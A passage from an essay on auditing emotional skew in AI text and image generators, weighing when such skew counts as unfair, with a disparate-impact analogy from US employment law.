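A mismatch in emotional norms amounts to emotional imperialism only when it also involves unequal power and contempt for the other group's norms. A chatbot that is slightly too cheerful for Finnish readers is mostly irritating. The charge of imperialism is more serious if a dominant company's software marks a minority's ordinary expressions of grief or anger as unsafe.

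Auditors can reduce the problem by recruiting raters from each affected population and reporting each group's answers separately. But local norms can be unfair too. If raters in some community considered anger fitting for men but not for women, a generator that matched their expectations would reproduce the double standard. Auditors would have to compare the outputs for men and women within that community, as well as checking them against local expectations.

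### Auditing every skew, calling some of it unfair

A middle position is that auditors should always examine emotion but treat it as a fairness issue only when its burdens fall unequally without good reason. An audit would report the overall skew relative to a stated baseline and any differences between groups. An overall excess of fear would be a problem of quality or well-being, while a difference between groups could also be unfair. This position fits the three cases well and lets auditors start before anyone has settled the correct mix of emotions.

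The strongest objection is that burdens almost never fall equally, so the distinction may not hold. Suppose a writing tool removes half the angry sentences from every email. Someone who writes two such sentences a month loses one, while someone who faces constant discrimination and writes 20 loses ten. The same rule takes more from the person with more reason to be angry. If this is unfair under the middle position, nearly every skew may be too, since people always differ in what they need to express and how strongly they react. If it isn't, the position leaves out the kind of burden that concerns Srinivasan.

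US employment law partly addresses a similar problem. A hiring rule that applies to everyone can still be unlawful discrimination if it excludes a much larger share of one protected group and the employer can't show that the job requires it. A rule is not discriminatory merely because it affects individuals differently through luck or temperament. By the same reasoning, the writing tool would be unfair if its softening harmed a socially recognized group much more than others and the developer had no good reason for it. A gloomy default would not be unfair if it bothered only people who dislike dark colors.

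This keeps the distinction, but it means auditors often can't draw it from a model's outputs alone. For the writing tool, they would need to know who uses it, what those people were trying to say, and whether the softened version helped or hurt them. For frightening pictures, they would need to compare the reactions of different groups of viewers, including people with anxiety disorders. Neither Mehta and Buntain nor Guo and colleagues measured any of this.
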